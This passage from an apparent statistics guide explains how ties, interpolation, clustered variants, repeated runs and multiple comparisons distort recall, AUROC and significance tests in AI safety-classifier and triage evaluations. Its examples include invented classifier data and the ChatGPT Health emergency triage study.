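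Scores built from a few small numbers also produce ties. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, scored each of a model's answers to maths problems by the fraction of three further attempts that agreed with it. The only possible scores were 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and 58 of the 60 answers scored 1. Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, looked for errors in a classifier's output by subtracting one rating between 0 and 3 from another, which allows only seven scores.

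### Eight Spanish requests with a score of 7

The invented classifier gives whole-number scores, and the table below shows their distribution. The 200 safe requests are a separate invented set, chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, so the classifier wrongly flags a larger share of them than of safe requests in ordinary traffic.

| Invented data | English positives | Spanish positives | Safe requests |
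| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 8 or more | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| Score of 7 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Score below 7 | 3 | 6 | 186 |
| Total | 30 | 24 | 200 |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 loses two English catches and eight Spanish ones.

| Invented data | English recall | Spanish recall | Gap | p value (Fisher's exact test) | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 8 | 83.3% | 41.7% | 41.7 points | 0.002 | 2% |
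| Threshold 7 | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 0.16 | 7% |

At threshold 8, Newcombe's interval for the gap runs from 16 to 61 points, which is strong evidence that the classifier catches fewer unsafe requests in Spanish. At threshold 7, the interval includes zero. Both results are correct because they measure recall at different thresholds. A third of the Spanish positives score exactly 7, which is higher than most safe requests but lower than most English positives. Whether that matters depends on the threshold the developer will use.

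The p values are valid only if the developer chose the threshold without looking at the gap. A developer who had seen the gap at each threshold could choose 8 to report a large disparity or 7 to report none.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Two classifiers may use their scales differently, so a threshold of 7 may be strict for one and lenient for the other. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate instead of the threshold. Suppose the developer wants recall at a false positive rate of 5%, which allows 10 false alarms among the 200 safe requests. A threshold of 8 gives 4 false alarms, and a threshold of 7 gives 14. No threshold gives exactly 10, because 10 safe requests scored 7 and the classifier must flag all of them or none.

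One solution is to calculate what would happen on average if the classifier flagged a random part of the tied group. It has four false alarms already and can afford six more, so it can flag this share of the group:

f = (10 − 4)/(14 − 4) = 0.6

On average, it would then also catch 60% of the tied positives:

tie-averaged recall = (positives above the tie + f × positives in the tie)/all positives

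English recall is (25 + 0.6 × 2)/30, or 87.3%, and Spanish recall is (10 + 0.6 × 8)/24, or 61.7%. The gap is 25.7 points.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) use the same average for a fixed review budget, where people can check only a certain number of a model's answers. If reviewers can check j more answers when they reach a tied group of G answers, W of which are wrong, they will find j × W/G errors in that group on average. This average is exact, so there is no need to simulate random choices.

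The other common rules give very different results for the same scores.

| Rule for a 5% target (invented data) | English recall | Spanish recall | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step down to threshold 8 | 83.3% | 41.7% | 41.7 points |
| Average over the tie | 87.3% | 61.7% | 25.7 points |
| Break the tie once, at random or by file order | 83.3% to 90% | 41.7% to 75% | 8.3 to 48.3 points |

**Stepping down** means using the threshold with the highest recall that stays within the target false positive rate. Song and Lee report recall this way. A developer could really use this threshold, but its actual false positive rate may be far below the target, here 2% instead of 5%. If the tied group is at the top of the scale, stepping down can mean flagging almost nothing. When Song and Lee allowed a false positive rate of 1% on the surveillance videos, the models' ratings had an average recall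 of 1.0%, while scores with almost no ties, calculated from the same models' output, averaged 16.5%.

**Random tie-breaking** gives the right recall on average, but a single run can be misleading. Suppose software flags each tied request with a probability of 60%. One run might flag both tied English positives and three of the eight Spanish ones, giving a p value of 0.004. Another might flag neither English positive and seven Spanish ones, giving a p value of 0.33. The gap would be significant at the 0.05 level in about 54% of runs.

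Breaking ties by file order is worse, because the order isn't random and the developer may not know that it matters. Many programs sort examples by score and leave tied ones in their original order. Suppose a program goes down the sorted list until it has flagged ten safe requests. If the file lists English positives first, then safe requests, then Spanish positives, the program catches both tied English positives and none of the eight Spanish ones, and the recall gap is 48.3 points. If the Spanish positives come first and the English ones last, the gap is 8.3 points.

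The tie-averaged figure avoids these accidents, but a deployed classifier could match it only by randomly deciding whether to flag each request that scored 7, which few developers would want for a safety decision. Fisher's test also needs whole numbers, so it can't use the tie-averaged catches of 26.2 and 14.8. The developer can use the average to compare systems at the same false positive rate, but should run the significance test at thresholds 7 and 8 and report both results.

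### Interpolating between thresholds

Linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the recall values measured at false positive rates of 2% and 7%, also gives the tie-averaged recall. At a rate of 5%, which is 60% of the way from 2% to 7%, recall is 87.3% for English and 61.7% for Spanish.

Interpolating linearly between two score values gives wrong answers. A threshold of 7.4 is 60% of the way from 8 to 7, so interpolation would put its false positive rate at 5%. But the classifier gives only whole-number scores, so a threshold of 7.4 flags the same requests as a threshold of 8, and the real rate is 2%.

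In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) found this error in the published results for DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI email assistants. DonkeyRail flags replies that closely resemble the emails the assistant has retrieved, because the resemblance may mean that a malicious instruction is copying itself. One version used a single similarity measure with a single cut-off, so it could give only two scores. At a threshold of 0.5, its reported false positive rate was 50.0%. Xiao counted the flagged replies directly and found that this version had flagged 23 of 1,500 safe replies, or 1.5%.

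The error was this large because there were only two scores. A threshold at the higher score flags 1.5% of safe replies, and a threshold at the lower score flags all of them. Since 0.5 is about halfway between the two scores, interpolation gave a rate of about 50%. The same error affected all 21 published versions of the classifier. Direct counting changed the false positive rate in 19 of them and only recall in the other two. For a version that combined three similarity measures, the false positive rate fell only slightly, from 2.2% to 1.9%.

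Interpolation can also distort summaries of precision. Song and Lee tested a model that answered only yes or no to whether a video was violent or otherwise anomalous. Its precision was at most 52.2% at any threshold, but a common method that draws straight lines between precision values gave an average precision of 74.1%. Without interpolation, the average was 50.7%. A score based on the same model's probabilities had an average precision of about 70% with either method, so the yes-or-no score appeared better only with interpolation.

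### Uncertainty in the threshold

The number of safe requests also matters when the false positive rate determines the threshold. With 200 safe requests, the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate is 0.8% to 5.0% at threshold 8 and 4.2% to 11.4% at threshold 7. The true rate at threshold 7 could therefore be within the 5% target, and the true rate at threshold 8 could be about 5%.

This uncertainty can change the comparison between languages. Suppose the true false positive rate at threshold 7 is 7%. In about one in six samples of 200 safe requests, the classifier would flag ten or fewer. The developer would conclude that threshold 7 meets the target and report a 15-point gap. With most other samples, the developer would move to threshold 8 and report a gap of nearly 42 points, even though the classifier and the 54 positives were the same.

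The intervals for recall don't include this uncertainty, because they treat the threshold as fixed. To measure a false positive rate of 5% to within about one percentage point, the developer would need roughly 1,800 safe requests. With that many, the developer can choose the threshold on one set of safe requests and then measure recall on the positives without adjusting it again.

### AUROC and tied pairs

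A measure called AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks examples, without requiring a threshold. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It also has a simpler meaning. Pair every positive with every safe example, and let C be the share of pairs in which the positive has the higher score and T the share in which the scores are tied. Then

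AUROC = C + T/2.

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A tied pair gets half credit because it gives no evidence either way, like a request that both systems catch in a paired test.

T is the number of tied pairs divided by the total number of pairs, where each pair has one positive and one safe example. The number of tied pairs at each score is the number of positives with that score times the number of safe examples with that score. Suppose the developer of the invented classifier had kept only the three score bands shown earlier, so all requests in the same band are tied.

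| Invented data | English | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 30 × 200 = 6,000 | 24 × 200 = 4,800 |
| Positive has the higher score | 5,272 | 3,448 |
| Tied | 678 | 1,236 |
| Safe request has the higher score | 50 | 116 |
| AUROC with half credit | 0.935 | 0.847 |
| Lowest and highest with ties in some order | 0.879 to 0.992 | 0.718 to 0.976 |

The last row shows what can happen if software processes tied examples one at a time. Each tied pair then gets full credit if the positive comes first and no credit if it comes second. AUROC is C + T if every tied positive comes first and C if every one comes last. The half-credit value is midway between these, so tie order can move AUROC by at most T/2 in either direction. In Spanish, 25.8% of pairs are tied, so the error can reach 12.9 points, enough to make the classifier appear to rank Spanish requests better than English ones.

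Song and Lee found that the evaluation code published with UCF-Crime, a surveillance video benchmark, processes tied frames one at a time. An average of 31.3% of pairs were tied in the models' ratings, so the order of the frames could move AUROC across a range of up to 31.3 points. This range measures the worst-case effect of an arbitrary order. It doesn't include sampling error, so it isn't a confidence interval.

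Sethi found a real change of this kind in a test of 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The test measured whether agreement among repeated attempts could separate right answers from wrong ones. Giving half credit for ties raised AUROC from 0.870 to 0.919 with four attempts, and from 0.926 to 0.945 with eight. The increase of 0.049 with four attempts means at least a tenth of the pairs were tied. Breaking ties by file order had made the method look worse than it was, but a different order could have made it look better.

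In the same test, the reported accuracy was 100% for the 30 answers with the highest agreement. The cut-off fell inside a group of eight tied answers, so the perfect score depended on their order in the file. Averaged over all orders, accuracy was 99.2%, and the worst order gave 96.7%, or one wrong answer out of 30.

When there are very few errors, ties can change AUROC a lot. In Sethi's separate test of 60 answers, four were wrong, and the agreement score had an AUROC of 0.75. Two of the wrong answers had low scores, and the other two scored 1, the same as all 56 correct answers. Half of the pairs of one wrong and one correct answer were therefore tied, and breaking those ties differently could have put AUROC anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

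Even a correct AUROC can be a poor guide to recall at the threshold a developer uses. Gulati and Wunder show that it is closely related to recall averaged over every possible review budget:

average recall = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC,

where π is the share of examples that are positives. When positives are rare, the average is almost the same as AUROC. A budget that covers 80% of examples counts as much in this average as one that covers 5%, although few safety teams could review 80% of their traffic. In one of their tests, a model's own verdict had a slightly higher AUROC than a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity (0.873 versus 0.858). With a review budget of 5%, however, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

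### Scores with fewer ties

Developers can often avoid ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities. Before a language model gives a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible rating. If it assigns 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the average is 7.4. Another request might also get a rating of 7 but have an average of 6.8, so a threshold of 7.2 would separate the two requests.

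On the surveillance videos, Song and Lee found that these averages reduced the share of tied pairs from 31.3% to 0.2% and raised the mean AUROC from 0.770 to 0.846. To check whether ties explained the improvement, they kept the original ratings and used the averages only to order tied examples. This recovered at least 95% of the average improvement on each of four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that the average rating was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons.

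More distinct scores don't always mean a better ranking. When Song and Lee ran one model with higher numerical precision, the number of distinct scores on the surveillance videos rose from 137 to 65,885, but AUROC rose only from 0.8526 to 0.8527. Some companies don't give customers their models' probabilities. Finer scores would let the developer of the invented classifier get much closer to a 5% false positive rate, but Spanish recall would still depend on 24 positives.

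### What to report

For each possible score, the most useful figures to publish are the number of positives in each subgroup and the number of safe examples. Readers can use these counts to calculate recall at any threshold, see how many examples are tied at the cut-off, and apply a different tie rule. A table of these counts for a classifier with 11 possible scores would have only 11 rows.

If there are too many distinct scores to list in a table, the developer can describe the ties instead. For each of six tests, Gulati and Wunder report the number of distinct scores, the size of the largest tied group, and the size of the group at the cut-off. Although between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, the largest group of identical scores had only 173 answers out of 4,883, and at a 5% review budget no more than two answers were tied at the cut-off. Rounding the scores to two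 decimal places before ranking would have created much larger ties.

The report should also state how it handles ties, as Sabbaghan and Caragea do for their seven-value score. They give tied pairs half credit in AUROC, and when a review budget runs out partway through a tied group, they count the expected share of that group. For the invented classifier, the developer could report English and Spanish recall of 83.3% and 41.7% at threshold 8, 90% and 75% at threshold 7, and a tie-averaged 87.3% and 61.7% at a false positive rate of 5%. The developer should also report that two English positives, eight Spanish positives and ten safe requests all scored 7, and say which threshold it chose before the test.

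## Do repeated runs and variants of one example count as more positives?

Suppose the developer in the invented example ran the classifier ten times on every unsafe request and got the same result each time. The totals would be 270 catches in 300 English runs and 180 in 240 Spanish ones. Recall would still be 90% and 75%, but Fisher's exact test on those totals would give a p value below 0.0001 instead of 0.16, even though the developer had found no new unsafe requests.

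Few people would count exact copies of an example as additional positives. The mistake is easier to make when a test includes many variants of each example, such as one patient's story with the race or sex changed, or when a chatbot's answer changes from run to run.

### Two emergencies and 64 responses

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently it told people to seek care. They published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in *Nature Medicine* that February.

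The team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as test results and vital signs. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, one for each combination of four features: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient reported false reassurance (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious) or false alarm, and whether cost, transport or work made care hard to reach. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, for a total of 960 responses. It had to choose one of four options: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already decided which answers were acceptable.

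The main result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its recall was 31 of 64, or 48%.

Those 64 responses came from four vignettes, which described only two emergencies. These were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. The study's supplementary tables give the count for each vignette.

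| Emergency vignette | Responses that under-triaged |
| --- | --- |
| Asthma, with test results | 13/16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15/16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5/16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0/16 |

In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that four emergency vignettes were very few for such a major claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. They also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses to these.

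The reviewer then pointed out that the system looked better on emergencies once the new results were included. The reviewer added that if the variations hardly affected the output, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed and said the 960 responses reflected the study's design rather than 960 independent clinical scenarios. The final paper says nobody has yet tested whether the failure extends to other acute conditions.

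| Emergencies included | Under-triaged | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma only | 28/32 | 88% |
| Ketoacidosis only | 5/32 | 16% |
| Asthma and ketoacidosis (the headline) | 33/64 | 52% |
| Those two and the four textbook emergencies | 33/192 | 17% |
| All except asthma | 5/160 | 3% |

These rates don't estimate how often ChatGPT Health under-triages the emergencies people bring to it, because the scenarios weren't a random sample of those emergencies. The team chose the textbook cases after seeing the first results, because they were classic, and ran them more than two weeks later, when OpenAI may have changed the model.

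The under-triage rate also depends on what counts as an emergency. In 12 other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. If the physicians had required the emergency department in those cases too, the rate in the main test would have been about 70%.

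The study is still strong evidence of a problem with one patient case. In 28 of 32 responses, ChatGPT Health told someone with a worsening asthma attack to wait, and changing the patient's race or sex made little difference.

### How much is a variant worth?

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. The 32 asthma responses form one cluster and the 32 ketoacidosis responses form another. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike results are within a cluster than between clusters. It is 0 if two results from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and 1 if all the results within each cluster are identical.

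With n results in clusters of m,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of positives = n / design effect.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the overall rate. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m and each cluster counts as one positive, as in the invented example with ten identical runs. Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of 25 related prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the test provides less than a third of the information that the same number of independent prompts would.

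We estimate ρ for the ChatGPT Health emergencies by comparing the variation between the two scenarios with the variation within them. The under-triage rates were 0.875 for asthma, 0.156 for ketoacidosis and 0.516 overall.

Between: B = 32 × [(0.875 − 0.516)² + (0.156 − 0.516)²] / (2 − 1) = 8.27

Within: W = [32 × 0.875 × 0.125 + 32 × 0.156 × 0.844] / (64 − 2) = 0.124

ρ = (B − W) / (B + 31 × W) = 0.67

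The design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.67, or about 22, and 64/22 is about 3. The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information about emergencies in general as three independent emergencies would.

More variants would hardly have helped. As clusters grow, the effective number of positives approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, here 2/0.67, or 3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to language models that rate one item repeatedly. In its tests, ten ratings of an item carried only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

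The figure of three is very rough, because two clusters can't support a reliable estimate of ρ. If the second scenario had also produced 28 failures in 32 responses, the estimate of ρ would have been slightly below zero and all 64 responses would have counted as independent, even though they came from only two emergencies. The figure also depends on how we define a cluster. Treating the four vignettes as separate clusters gives about six effective positives, but the two asthma vignettes describe the same patient. With the textbook emergencies included, ρ is 0.75 and the 192 responses count as about eight effective positives.

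The effective number is useful for judging how much a test can show, but it can't replace the sample size in every formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval, for example, needs a whole number of independent cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which lets each cluster have its own rate.

Correlations this high also occur in much larger tests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.90, so the benchmark provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the top three models were no longer distinguishable.

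### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related results without a separate estimate of ρ. In slightly simplified form,

SE = √(sum over clusters of d²) / n,

where d is the number of failures in a cluster minus the number expected at the overall rate. If related results tend to fail together, the values of d are large and the standard error grows.

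Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on popular benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large. A developer who translates 24 unsafe requests into ten languages should therefore not count them as 240 positives.

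At the overall failure rate for the ChatGPT Health emergencies, each scenario would have 16.5 failures. Asthma had 11.5 more and ketoacidosis had 11.5 fewer, so the clustered standard error is √(11.5² + 11.5²)/64, or 25.4 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points from the ordinary formula.

| 95% interval for the 52% under-triage rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, treating 64 responses as independent | 40% | 63% |
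| Clustered standard error, two scenarios | 2% | 101% |

Even the clustered interval is too narrow. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, explains that the method assumes independent clusters and that its guarantees hold only as the sample becomes very large. With few clusters, analysts often replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution. With two clusters, that multiplier is 12.7, and the interval covers every rate from 0% to 100%.

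A simpler approach is to analyze one result per cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 6,750 responses to 225 vignettes, or 30 runs each. Its analysis uses one proportion per vignette, because treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. With only two clusters, it is most informative to report just the two results, 28 out of 32 and 5 out of 32.

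Ignoring clusters can also create false associations. During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health was more confident when it was right. Its stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct responses and 76.1% for incorrect ones, with a p value below 0.001. When they allowed each vignette to have its own difficulty, the p value rose to 0.47. ChatGPT Health seems to have been more confident on easier vignettes, but its confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the same vignette.

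### Comparing variants of the same case

Variants are much more useful for testing whether the varied feature affects the system. Every vignette in the ChatGPT Health study appeared equally often with each race, so a difficult vignette affected both groups, as in a paired test.

Dividing by the design effect would be the wrong correction when comparing models on the same prompts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models each answered the same 120 prompts five times. For comparing different sets of prompts, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. But sharing the prompts made comparisons between models more precise, so the study shuffled results within each prompt to see how large a difference chance would produce.

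The ChatGPT Health study found one clear effect this way. In borderline vignettes, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the patient reported false reassurance or false alarm, compared with 8 of 240 when the patient reported neither. The p value was below 0.001 after correction for the study's eight planned tests.

The race comparison was much less certain. In vignettes where the patient clearly needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged White patients in 16 of 112 responses and Black patients in 19 of 112, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. Ramaswamy and colleagues say the data are compatible with anything from about 8 points in favor of Black patients to 14 points in favor of White patients, and conclude that the study can't settle whether the system treats the groups equally. The prompts stated race only for Black patients, so the study compared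 saying that a patient is Black with not mentioning race.

These 224 responses came from 14 vignettes, but 33 of the 35 failures were in the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. The entire racial difference came from the vignette of ketoacidosis with test results, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged in one of eight White variants and four of eight Black ones. The other 13 vignettes together had 15 failures for each race.

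The difference between 12.5% and 50% is large, but Fisher's test gives a p value of about 0.28 if we treat the 16 responses as independent. Pairing the variants by sex, reassurance and access to care gives a similar result. The supplementary tables quote all five failures, and in three pairs only the Black patient was under-triaged. McNemar's exact test gives 0.25, the lowest p value possible with three discordant pairs. This vignette was also one of many in which a gap could have appeared, which weakens the evidence further.

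ChatGPT Health answered each variant only once, so random variation between runs could explain the difference. Running each of the 16 variants 20 times would show whether ChatGPT Health consistently gives this patient less urgent advice when the prompt describes the patient as Black. The extra runs wouldn't show whether the same happens with other illnesses.

### What repeated runs measure

If a developer runs a system R times on each of n positives, the variance of its average recall is

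(between + within/R) / n.

"Between" is how much the chance of a catch varies from one positive to another. "Within" is how much the system's result varies across runs on the same positive, averaged over positives. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra positives reduce both.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the two terms in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's interval would have narrowed by more than 23%. Treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

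These figures come from one benchmark and a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Repetition helps more when outcomes vary more between runs. In Miller's hypothetical example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Two runs per question would cut the variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by two-thirds.

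The best number of runs per case also depends on how much a new case costs compared with a run. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, it was about 0.53 × √(cost of a new case / cost of a run). If a clinician has to label each positive, at 100 times the cost of a run, about five runs per positive would be best. If new positives are cheap, one run each is better. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs in a pilot to measure the system's randomness, and spending the rest of the budget on new cases.

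Whether a classifier's result for the same request varies between runs also matters for safety. Suppose one classifier always catches the same 18 of 24 unsafe requests and always misses the other six, while another has a 75% chance of catching each request on every attempt. Both have an average recall of 75%, but an attacker could get any of the 24 requests past the second classifier by trying a few times, and could never get the 18 past the first. Distinguishing the two classifiers requires repeated runs of each request, and ten would easily be enough.

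A report should therefore make clear whether it counts examples or runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the chance that a single response would be harmful.

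Training a system several times creates the same counting problem. For *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) built a system that silences false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care. They trained it with three random seeds and tested every version on the same alarms. When the monitor had no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 silenced alarms were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all the signals were available. (This is the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, which is different from recall.)

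Fisher's test on those totals would give a p value of about 0.001. Syed and Yasaei reported only the counts, because the same alarms recur across seeds and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. The published rates imply that the three versions silenced three, seven and six genuine alarms without a pulse signal, so the 16 may include as few as seven different alarms. The gap had the same direction for every seed, so a single unlucky training run probably doesn't explain it. But for the worst seed, the 95% interval for the share of genuine alarms silenced was wide, from 3.8% to 18.1%.

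### A replication with the same two emergencies

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate came from the test format. The original prompts required an answer of one of four letters and didn't allow clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (latest version October 2026) reports results for six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one variant of each of the original 60 vignettes. The team didn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

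| Format | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer in free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% |

With the original prompt, all eight failures in 48 responses came from the symptoms-only asthma vignette. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. Every answer they scored as under-triage fell in the 24-to-48-hour category, but many of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a condition was met, such as a high glucose reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't fully separate changes in the models' advice from changes in how it was scored.

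An earlier version of the paper claimed more broadly that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. On 17 newly written scenarios, five models had scored 6.4 percentage points higher with natural patient messages than with exam-style prompts. The team withdrew the claim because, on the original vignettes, free-text answers to patient-style messages scored 3.1 points lower than answers to the original prompt.

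The repeated runs show that format can matter a great deal for a particular model and patient. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Twenty-five runs are enough to establish a difference this large on one case, but runs on one case can't show how often the difference occurs on others.

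Fraile Navarro and colleagues compare the six models' 17% under-triage rate with ChatGPT Health's original answers to the same four prompts, one of which was under-triaged (25%). That 25% depends on which variant of the symptoms-only asthma vignette the replication used. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 variants, and the replication happened to use the one it did not under-triage. With any of the other 15, the rate would have been 50%.

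The replication is good evidence against treating 52% as a general failure rate for AI triage. It doesn't show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's failures, since the team didn't test that product. It also adds no new emergencies to the four vignettes behind the headline figure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say that their statistical tests ignore the links between related vignettes, and they plan a clustered analysis.

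Their clinical reviewer also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. If the reviewer is right, 28 of the original 33 failures were acceptable advice, and the main test contained only one emergency.

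## What changes when many subgroups are compared?

Many evaluations compare ten or more languages, topics or patient groups and highlight the one with the lowest recall. One subgroup will nearly always come last, even if the classifier works equally well in all of them. A low score in the worst of ten subgroups is therefore weaker evidence than the same score in a subgroup the developer picked before the test.

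### How bad does the worst of ten look by chance?

Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 85% in each of ten languages, and the developer tests it on 25 positives per language. The highest and lowest measured recalls will differ by about 22 points on average, by chance. Each measured recall has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/25), or 7.1 points, and the highest and lowest of ten independent values from a bell curve are 3.08 standard errors apart on average. Exact probabilities give nearly the same gap, with an average measured recall of 95% in the best language and 73% in the worst.

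Any one language has a 7% chance of scoring 72% or lower. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 51%.

A significance test comparing two languages is valid only if the developer chooses the pair before seeing the results. A typical outcome would be 24 out of 25 in the best language and 18 out of 25 in the worst, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p value of 0.049. If the developer always tested the best of the ten languages against the worst, the p value would be below 0.05 in 38% of evaluations, even if there were no true difference in any of the 45 possible pairs.

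Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six measures of disparity they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. For the variance between groups, they derive its exact size:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the ten-language example, the true variance is zero, but the observed variance would average 0.0051, a spread of about 7 points. Smaller groups have larger standard errors, so dividing the same people into more groups makes a model look less fair. An audit by language, with 40 groups, would tend to report more disparity than an audit by age, with 15, even if the model's performance varied equally by language and by age.

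Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias from the estimate, but not from a bootstrap interval around it. In simulations where a model performed equally well for 100 groups, ordinary bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, because resampling adds a second layer of sampling noise. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers, the intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time across four scenarios. In their test of a model that predicts income from US census data, recall appeared to differ by race and by age under the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals were consistent with no difference.

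### Three corrections

If there are no true differences, ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. With Fisher's test, whose real rate can be closer to 3%, the chance would be 26%.

Suppose the developer compares English with five other languages and gets the invented p values below. Each correction has its own cut-offs, and bold marks the results that remain significant.

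| p value (invented) | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | **0.010** | **0.010** | **0.010** |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | **0.0125** | **0.020** |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | **0.030** |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every p value. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

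**Holm's method** goes through the p values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests still undecided, which is five for the first, four for the second, and so on. It stops at the first p value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's method and always finds at least as many differences.

**Benjamini–Hochberg** keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences at or below a chosen level, here 5%. With m tests, the cut-off for the k-th smallest p value is 0.05 × k/m. The developer finds the largest p value at or below its cut-off, then reports the corresponding difference and every one with a smaller p value. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively correlated ones.

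Without any correction, four languages would differ significantly from English. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

All three methods reduce power, which is already low in small subgroups. If the original comparison of English and Spanish were one of ten, Bonferroni's cut-off would be 0.005, and the power to detect a true gap between 90% and 75% would fall from about 30% to about 9%. Reaching 80% power would take 170 positives in each subgroup instead of 100. With 27 of 30 English requests caught, the difference would be significant only if the classifier caught 13 or fewer of the 24 Spanish ones, instead of 16 or fewer. Holm's method would help little if only one language really differed, because its first cut-off is also 0.005.

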